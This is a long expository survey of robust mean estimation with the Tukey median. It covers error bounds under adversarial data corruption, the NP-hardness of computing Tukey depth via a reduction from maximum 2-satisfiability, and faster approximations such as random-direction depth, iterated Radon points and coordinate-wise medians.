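Zhu and colleagues also analyse an estimator that withstands replacement of any fraction of the data below one half. The analyst specifies a family of halfspace-symmetric distributions with a limit on how heavy their tails can be. The estimator finds the distribution in this family closest to the data and returns its centre. Distance here is the largest difference, over all halfspaces, between the probability the distribution gives a halfspace and the fraction of the data in it. David Donoho and Richard Liu proposed this kind of projection onto a family of distributions in 1988.

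Suppose the tails in the family are no heavier than those of a standard Gaussian. The clean distribution belongs to the family and differs from the corrupted data by at most ε on any halfspace, ignoring sampling error. The best fit is at least as close to the data, so it differs from the clean distribution by at most 2ε on any halfspace. Let R be the distance between the centres of these two distributions. With a boundary halfway between the centres, each distribution has a probability of at least Φ(R/2) on its own side, so the probabilities they give either side differ by at least 2Φ(R/2) − 1. This difference can't exceed 2ε, so R ≤ 2Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε).

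At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.51, almost the same as for the Tukey median. At ε = 0.2 it is 1.05, compared with 1.28 for the Tukey median, and at ε = 0.3, where the Tukey median has no guarantee, it is 1.68. The bound improves because a boundary halfway between the two centres separates them better than the boundaries used in the depth argument, which pass through the centres.

But the analyst has to know the tail limit in advance, and the estimate depends on the choice of coordinates. Zhu and colleagues left open whether any affine equivariant estimator can combine a breakdown point of 1/2 with good accuracy for halfspace-symmetric data, even with unlimited computing time. They also note that their projection method, like the Tukey median, may have no efficient algorithm.

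Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out how the best possible error behaves as ε approaches one half. For Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can replace points, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

d / (n(1−2ε)) and ε² log(e/(1−2ε)).

The first term is the usual sampling error for a clean sample of only n(1−2ε) points. Roughly, fake points placed to support a different mean can cancel an equal number of genuine ones. At ε = 0.49, a million points give the same sampling error as 20,000 clean ones. The second term comes from pairs of Gaussians that the attacker can make indistinguishable. It grows without limit as ε approaches one half, but slowly. Its square root rises only from about 1.1 at ε = 0.49 to about 1.3 at ε = 0.499. So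 the Gaussian problem itself does not force an estimator to fail when a quarter or a third of the points are corrupted.

### Data that are not Gaussian

The proof uses the facts that every halfspace through a Gaussian's centre holds half the probability and that depth falls quickly with distance from the centre. Chen and colleagues extend their guarantee to many elliptical distributions, which have the same elliptical contours as a Gaussian but can have much heavier tails. In a lopsided distribution, the Tukey median stays among the points that are deep in the clean data, but the mean may lie elsewhere.

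The Tukey median's error can grow with the dimension even when the data are symmetric. Chen and Tyler consider data whose coordinates are independent and follow the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric but has extremely heavy tails. This distribution has no mean, so the aim is to find its centre. The points above a given depth form a cube, whose corners are √d times as far from the centre as the middles of its faces. An attacker who adds points can move the Tukey median to a corner, which produces an error of √d × tan(πε/(1−ε)). At ε = 0.1, the error is 0.36 in each coordinate, which adds up to a distance of 36 in 10,000 dimensions. Chen and Tyler conjecture that no estimator that shifts along with the data can avoid this growth.

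Affine equivariance can help when a Gaussian has different spreads in different directions. *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* replaces d in the clean-data error with the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. For example, if 10 of 10,000 independent coordinates have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001, the effective rank is about 20. The error is then of order √(20/n) instead of √(10,000/n), though n must still be larger than some multiple of 10,000. The proof rescales the data to have the same spread in every direction. By symmetry, the error of any affine equivariant estimator then points in a random direction, so little of it falls on the 10 coordinates with large variance.

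This argument fails with contamination because an attacker can choose the direction of the error. The improved guarantee still holds if ε is at least of order √(d/n). Whether it holds for smaller ε is only partly settled, although a different estimator achieves the full bound.

Without the Gaussian assumption, requiring affine equivariance can make an estimator's error larger. *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation* (Chen and Cherapanamjeri, 2023) assumes only that the clean data have a mean and a finite variance in every direction. It measures error by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the largest error in any direction, measured in standard deviations of the clean data in that direction. Changing the coordinates does not affect this distance, so it is a natural standard for affine equivariant estimators.

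If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, corruption causes an error of order √ε in Euclidean distance for the best estimators. Chen and Cherapanamjeri show that the best possible error in Mahalanobis distance is of order √(dε), and that no estimator can keep this error bounded once ε reaches 1/(d+1). Both limits hold even if the attacker can only add points.

Suppose the data form d+1 equal, tight clusters at the corners of a simplex, and the attacker may have added any one of them. The other d clusters lie almost exactly on one face of the simplex, so the clean data have almost no variance perpendicular to that face, and even a small distance from it is many standard deviations. No point lies on all d+1 faces, so for any estimate, at least one choice of the false cluster makes the error very large in standard deviations. Gaussian data avoid this problem because the spread in every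 direction can be estimated from the bulk of the sample.

The Tukey median can do badly on such data even without an attacker. Chen and Cherapanamjeri take a distribution that puts nearly equal probability on the origin and on the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes, with one of these d points slightly more likely than the rest. That point is then the Tukey median, although the mean is close to the origin. The Mahalanobis error is at least √d/2, which is 50 standard deviations when d is 10,000. Depth depends on the number of points on each side of a boundary, regardless of their distance from it, so it doesn't reflect the very small variance along that axis.

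Chen and Cherapanamjeri's alternative uses distances as well as counts. For every direction and every subset that leaves out at most a fraction 1/(3d) of the points, the estimate's distance from the subset's mean in that direction must be at most twice the average distance of the subset's points from that mean. Helly's theorem guarantees that some point meets all these conditions, just as it guarantees a centre point. To estimate a mean, they divide the data into groups, average each group and apply the new median to the averages. The resulting estimator is affine equivariant. For ε up to 1/(6d), its error from corruption is of order √(dε), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

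## Why the Tukey median is hard to compute

These guarantees are useful only if someone can find the deepest point. A computer can do this almost instantly for points in a plane, but the best known exact algorithm would take about 30 billion years for 1,000 points in ten dimensions.

The Tukey median is hard to compute partly because a location's depth is defined as a minimum over every direction. As the boundary of a halfspace turns, the number of data points inside changes only when the boundary meets one of them, so checking finitely many boundaries is enough. But according to Clarkson, Eppstein and colleagues, in *Approximating Center Points with Iterated Radon Points*, checking a single location among n data points in d dimensions still means checking about n^(d−1) boundaries. This is not polynomial in n and d, because the exponent grows with the dimension.

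Measuring the depth of a given point, testing whether a given point is a centre point (one of depth at least 1/(d+1)), and finding the deepest point are three separate problems. All three are hard for arbitrary data, though papers often cite a proof about one as if it covered another.

### Depth as a question about hemispheres

To measure the depth of a point p, shift the coordinates so that p is at the origin, and treat each data point as a vector. The depth of p comes from the closed halfspace through the origin that holds the fewest vectors. All the other vectors lie strictly on the opposite side, in an open hemisphere if we picture them as points on a sphere. Emptying the closed side as far as possible is the same as filling the open side as far as possible, so

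n × depth(p) = n − (the largest number of vectors in any open hemisphere).

In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), Johnson and Preparata studied how to find the fullest hemisphere. The problem came from political science, where each vector holds one voter's preferences on d issues and the axis of the fullest hemisphere is a position that a majority is likely to support.

They proved that the problem is NP-complete when the dimension is part of the input. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of famous problems that have no known ones. Their proof covers both open and closed hemispheres. *On Generalization and Computation of Tukey's Depth* (2021) bases the hardness of depth on the closed version, but the formula above requires the open one.

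### Turning a formula into a set of points

The proof starts from a logic problem called maximum 2-satisfiability. It has m true-or-false variables and s clauses, each joining two variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or not y". The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes at least N clauses true. Checking whether all the clauses can be true at once is easy, but finding the largest number that can be is NP-hard. Johnson and Preparata showed how to convert any such set of clauses into a set of vectors, so that finding the hemisphere containing the most vectors gives the answer.

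The vectors have one coordinate for each variable, one reference coordinate, and 3t padding coordinates, where t is log₂(ms + 1) rounded up. Each choice of truth values corresponds to a direction whose coordinates are 1 for each true variable, −1 for each false one, 1.5 for the reference coordinate, and 0 for the padding. A vector lies in the hemisphere around this direction if its inner product with the direction is positive.

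Each clause contributes one vector, with 4 in the coordinate of each variable that appears unnegated, −4 for each that appears negated, 1 in the reference coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The vector's inner product with the direction is 9.5 if both halves of the clause are true, 1.5 if one is true and −6.5 if neither is, so the vector is in the hemisphere exactly when the clause is true.

The clause vectors alone are not enough, because a direction with 0 for every variable and 1 in the reference coordinate has a positive inner product with all of them but doesn't correspond to any truth values. Two more families of vectors penalize such directions enough to rule them out as solutions.

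- Family A has, for each variable, vectors with ±1 in that variable's coordinate, 1 in the reference coordinate and every possible pattern of ±1 in the padding. There are 2m × 2^(3t) of them.
- Family B has, for each variable, vectors with ±4 in that variable's coordinate, −2 in the reference coordinate and every pattern of ±1 in the last t padding coordinates, with 0 in the rest of the padding. There are 2m × 2^t of them.

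If a direction encodes truth values, its inner product with any vector in A is 0.5 or 2.5, so all of A is in the hemisphere. With a vector in B it is 1 if the sign of the ±4 matches the variable's truth value and −7 otherwise, so exactly half of B is in the hemisphere. The total is

|A| + |B|/2 + (the number of true clauses),

where |A| and |B| are the sizes of the families and depend only on m and s.

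We still have to show that no other direction does better than the best choice of truth values. Take any direction whose hemisphere holds at least |A| + |B|/2 + N vectors, and call its reference coordinate r.

1. Family A is 2^(2t) times as large as B, so the direction can leave out only a tiny part of A. The vectors in A form pairs that agree in the reference coordinate and are opposite everywhere else. If r were negative, at least one vector of each pair would be outside the hemisphere, which is half the family. Similar pairings rule out r = 0 and show that r is at least the sum of the absolute values of the last t padding coordinates.
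2. The vectors in B form pairs in the same way, but with −2 in the reference coordinate. Since r is positive, at most one of each pair can be in the hemisphere, so B contributes at most |B|/2.
3. If some variable's coordinate were smaller than r/4 in absolute value, all of that variable's vectors in B would be outside. That would cost 2^t vectors, which is more than the total number of clauses, so the clause vectors could not make up the loss. Every variable's coordinate is therefore clearly positive or clearly negative, and its sign gives a truth value.
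4. At least N clause vectors must then be in the hemisphere. If a clause is false under these truth values, its inner product with the direction is at most −4(r/4 + r/4) + r = −r, so its vector is outside. At least N clauses are therefore true.

The fullest hemisphere thus holds |A| + |B|/2 vectors plus the largest number of clauses that can be true together. No vector lies on the boundary of a hemisphere whose direction encodes truth values, so the result is the same for open and closed hemispheres. The number of vectors is at most a fixed power of the size of the formula, and every coordinate is −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 or 4, so the problem's hardness does not depend on enormous datasets or complicated numbers.

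### A formula with two variables

For example, the variables x and y and the clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" give m = 2 and s = 3, so t = 3 and the vectors have 2 + 1 + 9 = 12 coordinates. Family A has 2,048 vectors, family B has 32, and there are three clause vectors, for a total of 2,083 points.

Without the padding zeros, the clause vectors are (4, 4, 1), (4, −4, 1) and (−4, 4, 1). If x is true and y is false, the direction is (1, −1, 1.5), and its inner product with the third clause vector is −4 − 4 + 1.5 = −6.5. The table gives the inner products for all four choices of truth values. Each hemisphere also contains the 2,048 vectors of A and 16 of the vectors of B.

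| x | y | "x or y" | "x or not y" | "not x or y" | Points in the hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2,067 |
| true | false | 1.5 | 9.5 | −6.5 | 2,066 |
| false | true | 1.5 | −6.5 | 9.5 | 2,066 |
| false | false | −6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2,066 |

The hemisphere centered on the direction with 0 for both variables contains all of A and all three clause vectors but none of B, for a total of only 2,051 points. The fullest hemisphere contains 2,067, so the emptiest closed halfspace through the origin contains 16, and the depth of the origin is 16/2,083. In general, the emptiest halfspace contains |B|/2 points plus one for each clause that the best choice of truth values leaves false. An algorithm that measured depth exactly would therefore solve the logic problem.

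### Testing a centre point

Testing whether a point is a centre point is no easier, even though it only requires checking whether the depth reaches a fixed level. Adding copies of the tested point to the data can move that level to wherever it is needed, because each copy adds one to the number of points in every closed halfspace containing the tested point but only 1/(d+1) to the number required.

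In the 12-dimensional example, a centre point needs at least 1/13 of the data in every closed halfspace that contains it. Adding 156 copies of the origin brings the total to 2,239 points, so a centre point needs at least 172.2 points in each such halfspace. The emptiest halfspace containing the origin holds 16 + 156 = 172, so the origin fails. If the best choice of truth values had left one clause false, the count would have been 173 and the origin would have passed. Adding copies of the origin also works for larger formulas, so a fast test for centre points would quickly decide whether a given number of clauses can be true together.

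Miller and Sheehy (2010) state in *Approximate Centerpoints with Proofs* that testing whether a point is a centre point is coNP-complete. The "co" means that "no" is the answer that is easy to check. A single halfspace that contains the point and too few data points proves that it is not a centre point. Proving that it is one requires showing that no such halfspace exists, and nobody expects a short general way of doing that for arbitrary data.

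### Finding the deepest point

A short argument shows that a fast algorithm for finding the Tukey median, the deepest point, would also give a fast way to measure the depth of other points. The argument is needed because an algorithm could in principle find the median without being able to measure depth elsewhere.

Suppose we want to find *k*, the smallest number of data points in any closed halfspace through *p*. We add one dimension, so that the original data lie in a hyperplane, and choose a point *q* outside it. We then place *a* extra points at *p* and *b* extra points at *q*, where *a* and *b* are each larger than the number of points in the original dataset.

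Any location off the segment from p to q has a halfspace that avoids both piles, so it is shallower than either. A halfspace can cut off q alone, so the emptiest halfspace at q holds b points. A halfspace through p can avoid q by tilting slightly, so the emptiest halfspace at p holds a + k points. Locations between the two piles are no deeper than the shallower pile. The Tukey median is therefore at p if a + k > b and at q if a + k < b. Doubling every original point makes k even, so choosing pile sizes that differ by an odd number prevents ties. A few runs with different pile sizes determine k, so finding the Tukey median is NP-hard too.

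Later papers sometimes cite Thorsten Bernholt's *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute* (2006) for this result, but the nine estimators and measures listed in its abstract do not include the Tukey median. Four are regression methods that fit a line or plane while limiting the effect of the worst-fitting points: least median of squares, least quantile of squares, least trimmed squares and least trimmed absolute deviations. Two others are based on a compact core of the data. The minimum volume ellipsoid is the smallest ellipsoid that covers about half the points, and the minimum covariance determinant uses the half whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The rest are constrained M-estimators, projection depth and the Stahel–Donoho estimator, which gives less weight to points that look extreme in some direction.

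Bernholt's list shows that many other classical robust methods for multivariate data are also hard to compute. Popular software uses random searches, which usually work but are not guaranteed to find the right answer. Bernholt constructed a dataset on which a standard routine for least trimmed squares in the statistical language R has a probability of less than 0.0001 of finding it.

The two-pile argument does not show that finding a centre point is hard, because both piles are centre points if the original data have at least two dimensions. The hardness of testing does not show this either, since an algorithm might build a centre point together with a proof that it is one. Clarkson and colleagues say only that finding an exact centre point "seems to be a difficult task".

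### Rough estimates of depth are hard too

In the two-variable example, one false clause changes the depth by only one point in 2,083, a difference an analyst would rarely care about. A rough estimate of depth would therefore be enough, but for arbitrary data, approximating depth is also hard. Bremner, Chen and colleagues note in *Output-Sensitive Algorithms for Tukey Depth and Related Problems* that measuring depth is APX-hard when the dimension is part of the input. This rules out polynomial-time approximation to within arbitrarily small relative error unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

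They credit this to Edoardo Amaldi and Viggo Kann, who studied how many of a set of conflicting linear inequalities can hold at once. Each data vector gives one inequality, which holds when the vector lies in the chosen hemisphere.

Machine learning researchers later found how poor the best possible approximation is while studying classifiers that separate "yes" examples from "no" examples with a flat boundary. If we add a constant coordinate to each example and then reverse the sign of the "no" examples, a classifier becomes a direction, and the examples it labels correctly are the vectors in the open hemisphere centered on that direction. The best classifier therefore corresponds to the open hemisphere that contains the most vectors.

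*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) traces the progress on this problem. Amaldi and Kann proved that it is NP-hard to always find a classifier that gets more than 261/262 of the largest possible number of labels right. Two other groups lowered the fraction to 415/418 and then 84/85. Finally, two groups working independently lowered it to any fraction above one half. It cannot go below one half, because either a given direction or its opposite gets at least half the labels right, provided no example lies on the boundary.

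Feldman and colleagues proved that the problem stays this hard even if a very simple rule, which only requires certain features to be present or absent, fits almost all the examples. Their reduction produces two kinds of dataset that are NP-hard to tell apart. In one kind, some hemisphere holds nearly all the vectors, so the origin has a depth close to 0. In the other, no hemisphere holds much more than half, so the origin's depth is close to 1/2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish a point at the edge of the data, with depth 0.01, from one with depth 0.49, which is about as deep as the centre of a symmetric distribution.

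This limit applies to points that someone else has chosen, but an algorithm that picks its own point can do better. Clarkson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly combines small groups of points to find a point with a depth of at least order 1/d² in polynomial time. Miller and Sheehy's version also produces a quickly checkable proof of the point's depth.

### The best exact algorithms

The problem is NP-hard when the dimension can grow, but it can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed dimension. Johnson and Preparata gave one such algorithm in the same paper. They observed that among the closed hemispheres containing the most data vectors, at least one has a data vector on its boundary. The algorithm therefore tries each of the n vectors as the boundary vector, projects the data onto the hyperplane perpendicular to it, and solves the remaining problem in one dimension fewer. When it reaches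 two dimensions, it sorts the vectors by angle and sweeps a half-plane around the origin, updating the count as each vector enters or leaves. The total time is of order n^(d−1) log n for fixed d. Open hemispheres need more bookkeeping, but the order is the same. Johnson and Preparata recommended the method for dimensions of about four or less.

*Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (2015) dates the first algorithms for the depth of a point in more than two dimensions to 1998. Johnson and Preparata's algorithm could already compute this depth twenty years earlier, with the same order of running time, since depth is n minus the count they computed.

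Bremner and colleagues have a faster method for shallow points. It uses linear programming, a standard way to solve a set of linear inequalities, to look for a halfspace that contains the given point and no data. If none exists, the linear program returns at most d data points, at least one of which must be in any halfspace that contains the given point. The algorithm sets each of these aside in turn and repeats the search with the remaining data. If the emptiest halfspace holds k points, this takes about d^k linear programs. For an outlier with k = 3 in ten dimensions, that is a manageable 1,000 or so. Near the middle of 1,000 points, k is in the hundreds, and the method becomes impractical. A related method by Jiří Matoušek needs about k^d linear programs instead, but for k = 400 that is still about 10²⁶.

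Finding the deepest point looks even harder, because its location is unknown. The points that reach a given depth form a region bounded by hyperplanes, each of which passes through d data points. About n^d hyperplanes are candidates, and each gives one inequality. Clarkson and colleagues calculated that 500 points in three dimensions produce about 20 million inequalities.

In 2004 Timothy Chan found a way to avoid listing all the inequalities. His algorithm splits them into groups and takes the groups in random order. It quickly tests whether the best point found so far violates any inequality in a group, and works through the group only if it does. Because the order is random, it rarely has to. *Optimal Algorithms for Geometric Centers and Depth* (Chan, Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) gives the expected running time as order n log n in the plane, compared with n log³ n or more for earlier algorithms,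 and order n^(d−1) for any fixed dimension d of three or more. By this measure, finding the deepest point takes no longer than measuring the depth of one given point by the standard methods.

Chan and colleagues think this is probably the best possible. An algorithm for the greatest depth in d dimensions can also decide whether any d of n points in d−1 dimensions lie on a common hyperplane, and researchers believe that this takes at least order n^(d−1) steps. The paper also extends the technique to compute the whole region above a given depth in the plane, in order n log² n steps. In higher dimensions, the technique takes about n^⌊d/2⌋ steps to find a point whose emptiest halfspace holds some small fixed number of data points. That is 10¹⁵ steps for 1,000 points in ten dimensions, and such a point has far too little depth to give much protection.

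The table shows how long it would take to find the Tukey median of 1,000 points at a billion steps per second. It assumes exactly n log₂ n steps in the plane and n^(d−1) steps in higher dimensions.

| Dimension | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| 4 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 5 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 7 | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| 8 | 10²¹ | 32,000 years |
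| 10 | 10²⁷ | 32 billion years |

Each extra dimension multiplies the running time by 1,000, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only one more dimension in the same time. The actual running time is even longer, because it also includes a factor that usually grows exponentially with d. Using fewer points would reduce the time but also the accuracy. In ten dimensions, 1,000 points already leave a sampling error of order √(10/1,000) = 0.1, about as large as the error from corrupting a tenth of the data.

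### A hard estimator and a hard problem

The hardness proofs concern arbitrary datasets, and the datasets they construct do not resemble a Gaussian sample with some bad points. Johnson and Preparata's points encode a logical formula, and in the two-pile argument most of the data sit at two locations. On a clean Gaussian sample, the sample mean is at least as accurate as the Tukey median, up to a constant factor, and takes about nd steps to compute.

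Corrupted data are less clear-cut. An attacker who controls a tenth of the points can place them anywhere, and might be able to arrange them so that the exact Tukey median is hard to find. But the analyst only needs a point within order ε of the true mean, whatever its depth. The other nine tenths of the data are still Gaussian, and an algorithm can use properties of the Gaussian that the definition of depth doesn't use, such as its known variance in every direction.

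NP-hardness of the Tukey median therefore leaves open whether some other estimator is both fast and about as accurate on Gaussian samples with a small corrupted fraction. Ruling that out would require showing that every fast algorithm fails on such samples, but the reduction from logical formulas only produces specially built datasets. Researchers do have evidence of a much narrower gap between the best possible accuracy and the best accuracy fast algorithms can achieve, but it comes from different arguments about the estimation problem itself.

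## Approximations and simpler medians, and what they lose

When an attacker supplies a tenth of the data, the Tukey median of a large Gaussian sample errs by at most 0.28, but nobody can compute it in 10,000 dimensions. Faster methods either approximate Tukey depth or define the middle more simply. Their errors range from about 6 to 100 in the running example, where the clean points are standard Gaussian with mean 0 and the attacker's tenth of the sample sits at (1, 1, ..., 1).

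### Depth in random directions

A point's depth is a minimum over all directions, so it can be approximated by trying only some of them. Dyckerhoff and, independently, Cuesta-Albertos and Nieto-Reyes proposed drawing k directions at random. The method projects the data onto each direction and finds the share of points at or beyond the given point. The smallest share is the point's random Tukey depth. Computing it takes about knd steps for n points in d dimensions. The random depth can overestimate the true depth but never underestimate it, because the direction that gives the true minimum may not be among those drawn.

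Even in the plane, the number of random directions needed has no upper limit. *On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira, 2023) gives the example of points along a parabola. Each point lies outside the convex hull of the others, so its depth among them is 0. But if the parabola is almost flat, only directions very close to vertical give this value. Flattening the parabola only rescales one axis, which leaves the true depth unchanged, so random Tukey depth depends on the choice of coordinates while true depth does not.

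Briend and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data come from a log-concave distribution with variance 1 in every direction. They find that the number of directions needed depends on the point's depth.

Most points are very shallow, and checking a few random directions is enough to show it. A clean point in the 10,000-dimensional example lies about 100 from the centre, so its true depth is practically zero. Its position along a random direction is a standard Gaussian value, so there is a 5% chance that less than 5% of the distribution lies beyond it. The chance that none of 100 random directions shows a depth below 5% is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The number of directions needed does not grow with the dimension. This holds for most points, but some shallow points are much harder to detect. For data spread evenly over a cube, the middle of a face has depth 0 but appears to have a depth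 of at least 1/4 unless the number of directions is exponential in the dimension.

Random directions are much worse at estimating the depth of intermediate points. In a standard Gaussian, a point of depth 0.1 lies 1.28 from the centre. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line from the centre to that point, so the projected distance is typically only a hundredth as large, about 0.013. The share of the distribution beyond the point is then Φ(−0.013), so the point appears to have a depth of 0.495. The best of a million random directions gives a projected distance about 4.9 times larger, which lowers the apparent depth only to 0.475. Lowering it to 0.4 would take about 10⁸⁸ directions.

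Briend and colleagues prove that the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension for every depth strictly between 0 and 1/2. Their proof uses the fact that if a region covers half of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all the rest of the sphere is very close to it. For any point, at least half of all directions give a share of 1/2 or more, because the shares in opposite directions add up to 1. The share changes little between neighbouring directions, so almost every direction gives a share close to 1/2.

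At the centre of a halfspace-symmetric distribution, every direction gives a depth of exactly 1/2, so the random depth is correct there however few directions are used. Other points appear slightly shallower, so the random depth can locate the centre of clean data. Briend and colleagues show that of order d log d directions are enough, or about 92,000 in 10,000 dimensions if the constant is 1. Finding the point with the greatest random depth is also fast. Requiring a given depth in one direction limits how far the point can lie along that direction. This limit is a linear inequality, so linear programming can handle all the directions together.

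For n clean points in d dimensions, the error bound for the random Tukey median is of order d/√n, compared with √(d/n) for the sample mean. With 100 million clean points in 10,000 dimensions, the sample mean errs by about 0.01, while the bound for the random Tukey median is still of order 1.

### An attack that random directions miss

The theorem about locating the centre assumes independent draws from a single distribution, with no attacker. On clean data, a difference in apparent depth of only 0.025 (0.475 against 0.5) is enough to rule out a point 1.28 from the centre. An attacker who adds a tenth of the data can change the share of points in a halfspace by 0.05, twice that difference.

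Suppose an analyst with unlimited data tries 92,000 random directions on the running example. The attacker's points lie 100 from the true mean, so their position along a random direction roughly follows a standard Gaussian. In the most extreme direction, their position is about 4.4. The true mean appears to have a depth of 0.45, which is half of the nine tenths of the data that is clean.

If a point lies 6 units from the true mean in the direction of the attacker's points, a halfspace that starts there and faces away from the attacker contains more than half of the clean points, so its share of all points is above 0.45. A halfspace facing the attacker contains fewer clean points but also all of the attacker's points, which make up a tenth of the total. Along the most revealing direction, the 6 units shrink to 6 × 4.4/100 = 0.26, and the share is 0.9 × Φ(−0.26) + 0.1, or about 0.46.

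The point therefore appears slightly deeper than the true mean, although its real depth is only about 0.1. An analyst who picks the point with the greatest random depth could easily end up 6 units from the true mean. Using a million directions would hardly help, because a point 5.7 units away would still appear deeper than the true mean.

Directions based on the data do better against this attack, because the line from the true mean to any of the attacker's points runs along the diagonal, which is the direction the analyst needs. Rousseeuw and Struyf tried several methods of this kind in 1998. Chen, Morin and Wagner analysed one such method in *Absolute Approximation of Tukey Depth* (2012). It picks d−1 data points at random, takes the hyperplane through them and the given point, and projects all the data onto the line perpendicular to that hyperplane. In tests on four- and five-dimensional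 datasets of 150 to 1,484 points, the method usually found the exact depth and was rarely off by more than two points.

The guarantee is impractical in high dimensions. To get within 0.1 of the true depth with a probability of about 63%, the analysis requires up to 10^(d−1) repetitions in d dimensions, which is 10,000 in five dimensions and 10^9,999 in 10,000 dimensions.

### Iterated Radon points

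The centre-point algorithm of Clarkson and colleagues doesn't use directions. Its basic step combines d+2 points into one, called a Radon point. By Radon's theorem, any d+2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect, and a Radon point is any point in that intersection. If four points in the plane form a convex quadrilateral, the Radon point is where its diagonals cross. Otherwise, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and that point is the Radon point.

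The general method for finding a Radon point uses d+2 coefficients, not all zero, that sum to zero and make the weighted sum of the points zero. The two sums give d+1 linear equations in d+2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution always exists, and finding it takes about d³ steps. The points with positive coefficients form one group and the others form the second. The Radon point is the average of the first group, weighted by its coefficients.

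Any halfspace that contains the Radon point also contains at least one point from each group. If it missed a whole group, it would miss that group's convex hull, which includes the Radon point. A Radon point therefore has depth at least 2/(d+2) among the d+2 points that produced it.

The algorithm draws random groups of d+2 data points, replaces each group with its Radon point, and repeats this with groups of Radon points until only one is left. Suppose each point in some round lies in a particular halfspace with probability p. A Radon point in the next round can lie there only if at least two of the d+2 points that produced it do, which happens with probability at most p² × (d+1)(d+2)/2.

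In ten dimensions, this is 66p². For a halfspace that contains 1% of the data, the probability falls to 0.66% after one round, 0.29% after two, 0.05% after three, about 3 in 100 million after five and about 10⁻⁴⁸ after eight. With 1,000 data points, about 10³⁰ halfspaces need checking, so the final point almost certainly avoids every halfspace with 1% of the data or less.

The probability shrinks only if p starts below 2/((d+1)(d+2)), which is 1/66 in ten dimensions. The guaranteed depth is therefore of order 1/d². Clarkson and colleagues developed the method partly to divide the grids used in scientific computing into balanced pieces. Those grids have two or three dimensions and no attacker, so this depth is useful there.

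The simple version is slow, since eight rounds in ten dimensions start from 12⁸, or about 430 million, random draws. Clarkson and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time version that keeps a pool of fixed size and replaces all of it in each round, which takes about d⁹ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Har-Peled and Jones reduced this to about d⁷ in *Journey to the Center of the Point Set* (2017) by replacing one random point of the pool at a time. *Centerpoints with Few Radon Points* (da Fonseca and Dutta, 2026) reduces it further, to about d^5.4. Earlier proofs ran enough rounds to make every point in the final pool deep, but an analyst needs only one deep point, which takes far fewer rounds.

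Other recent work improves the guaranteed depth. *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension* (Dutta and Pisula, 2026) replaces Radon points with points that lie in the convex hulls of about log d groups at once. Any halfspace that contains such a point also contains at least one data point from each group, whereas a Radon point guarantees only two. This raises the guaranteed depth to order 1/(d log d log log d), close to 1/(d+1), the best possible guarantee for arbitrary data. In 2024 Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri reached order 1/d in polynomial time, but only after adding a little random noise to the data or for a weaker notion of approximation. Dutta and Pisula consider his algorithm impractical because it runs for at least 2⁸⁰ × d¹⁶ rounds.

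### Depth that the attacker can supply

None of these guarantees protects against an attacker who controls a tenth of the data. If an attacker places a fraction ε of the points at one location, that location has depth at least ε, however far it is from the rest of the data. An algorithm that guarantees only a lower depth may therefore return it.

In 10,000 dimensions, a depth of 1/d² is one in a hundred million. With fewer than about 400 million data points, every data point has the depth that da Fonseca and Dutta guarantee, and their algorithm returns any one of them, which could be one of the attacker's.

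The basic Radon step does even worse on the running example. A random group of 10,002 points contains about 9,000 clean points and 1,000 copies of the attacker's point, so it has only about 9,001 distinct locations. With so few locations in 10,000 dimensions, the equations for a Radon point almost always require every clean point to have a coefficient of zero. Only the attacker's copies remain, so the Radon point is exactly (1, 1, ..., 1). After one round, every point in the pool is there, 100 units from the true mean. This location has a depth of 0.1, ten million times the promised level, so the result still satisfies the guarantee.

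Guaranteeing a depth somewhat above ε would be useful. With unlimited data, if an attacker adds a tenth of the points, a location at distance r from the true mean has a depth of at most 0.9 × Φ(−r) + 0.1, so any point with a depth of 0.2 lies within 1.22 of the true mean, in any dimension. But no algorithm can guarantee a depth of 0.2 for arbitrary data in more than four dimensions, because some datasets have no point deeper than 1/(d+1). A useful algorithm has to rely on most of the data being Gaussian, or at least well behaved.

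### The coordinate-wise and geometric medians

A simpler approach drops depth and uses a median that is easy to compute, such as the coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each coordinate. Computing it takes about nd steps, and each of its coordinates is as robust as a one-dimensional estimate can be.

In the running example, the attacker's values lie to the right of the middle in every coordinate, so each median moves by 0.14, as in one dimension. Over 10,000 coordinates, the errors combine to √(10,000 × 0.14²) = 14.

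This is worse than the sample mean's error of 10. The coordinate-wise median does better only when the bad points are far away. If they sat at 1,000 in every coordinate, the mean would be off by 10,000, while the coordinate-wise median would still be off by 14.

For small ε, the worst error of the coordinate-wise median is about 1.25ε√d when the attacker adds points. The factor √d appears because the attacker can use the same bad points to shift every coordinate at once. The error also depends on the choice of axes. If the analyst rotated the data so that the diagonal became an axis, the attack would affect only that coordinate and the error would be 0.14, but the analyst doesn't know the direction of the attack.

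The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. It does not change when the axes are rotated, and it can also be computed quickly.

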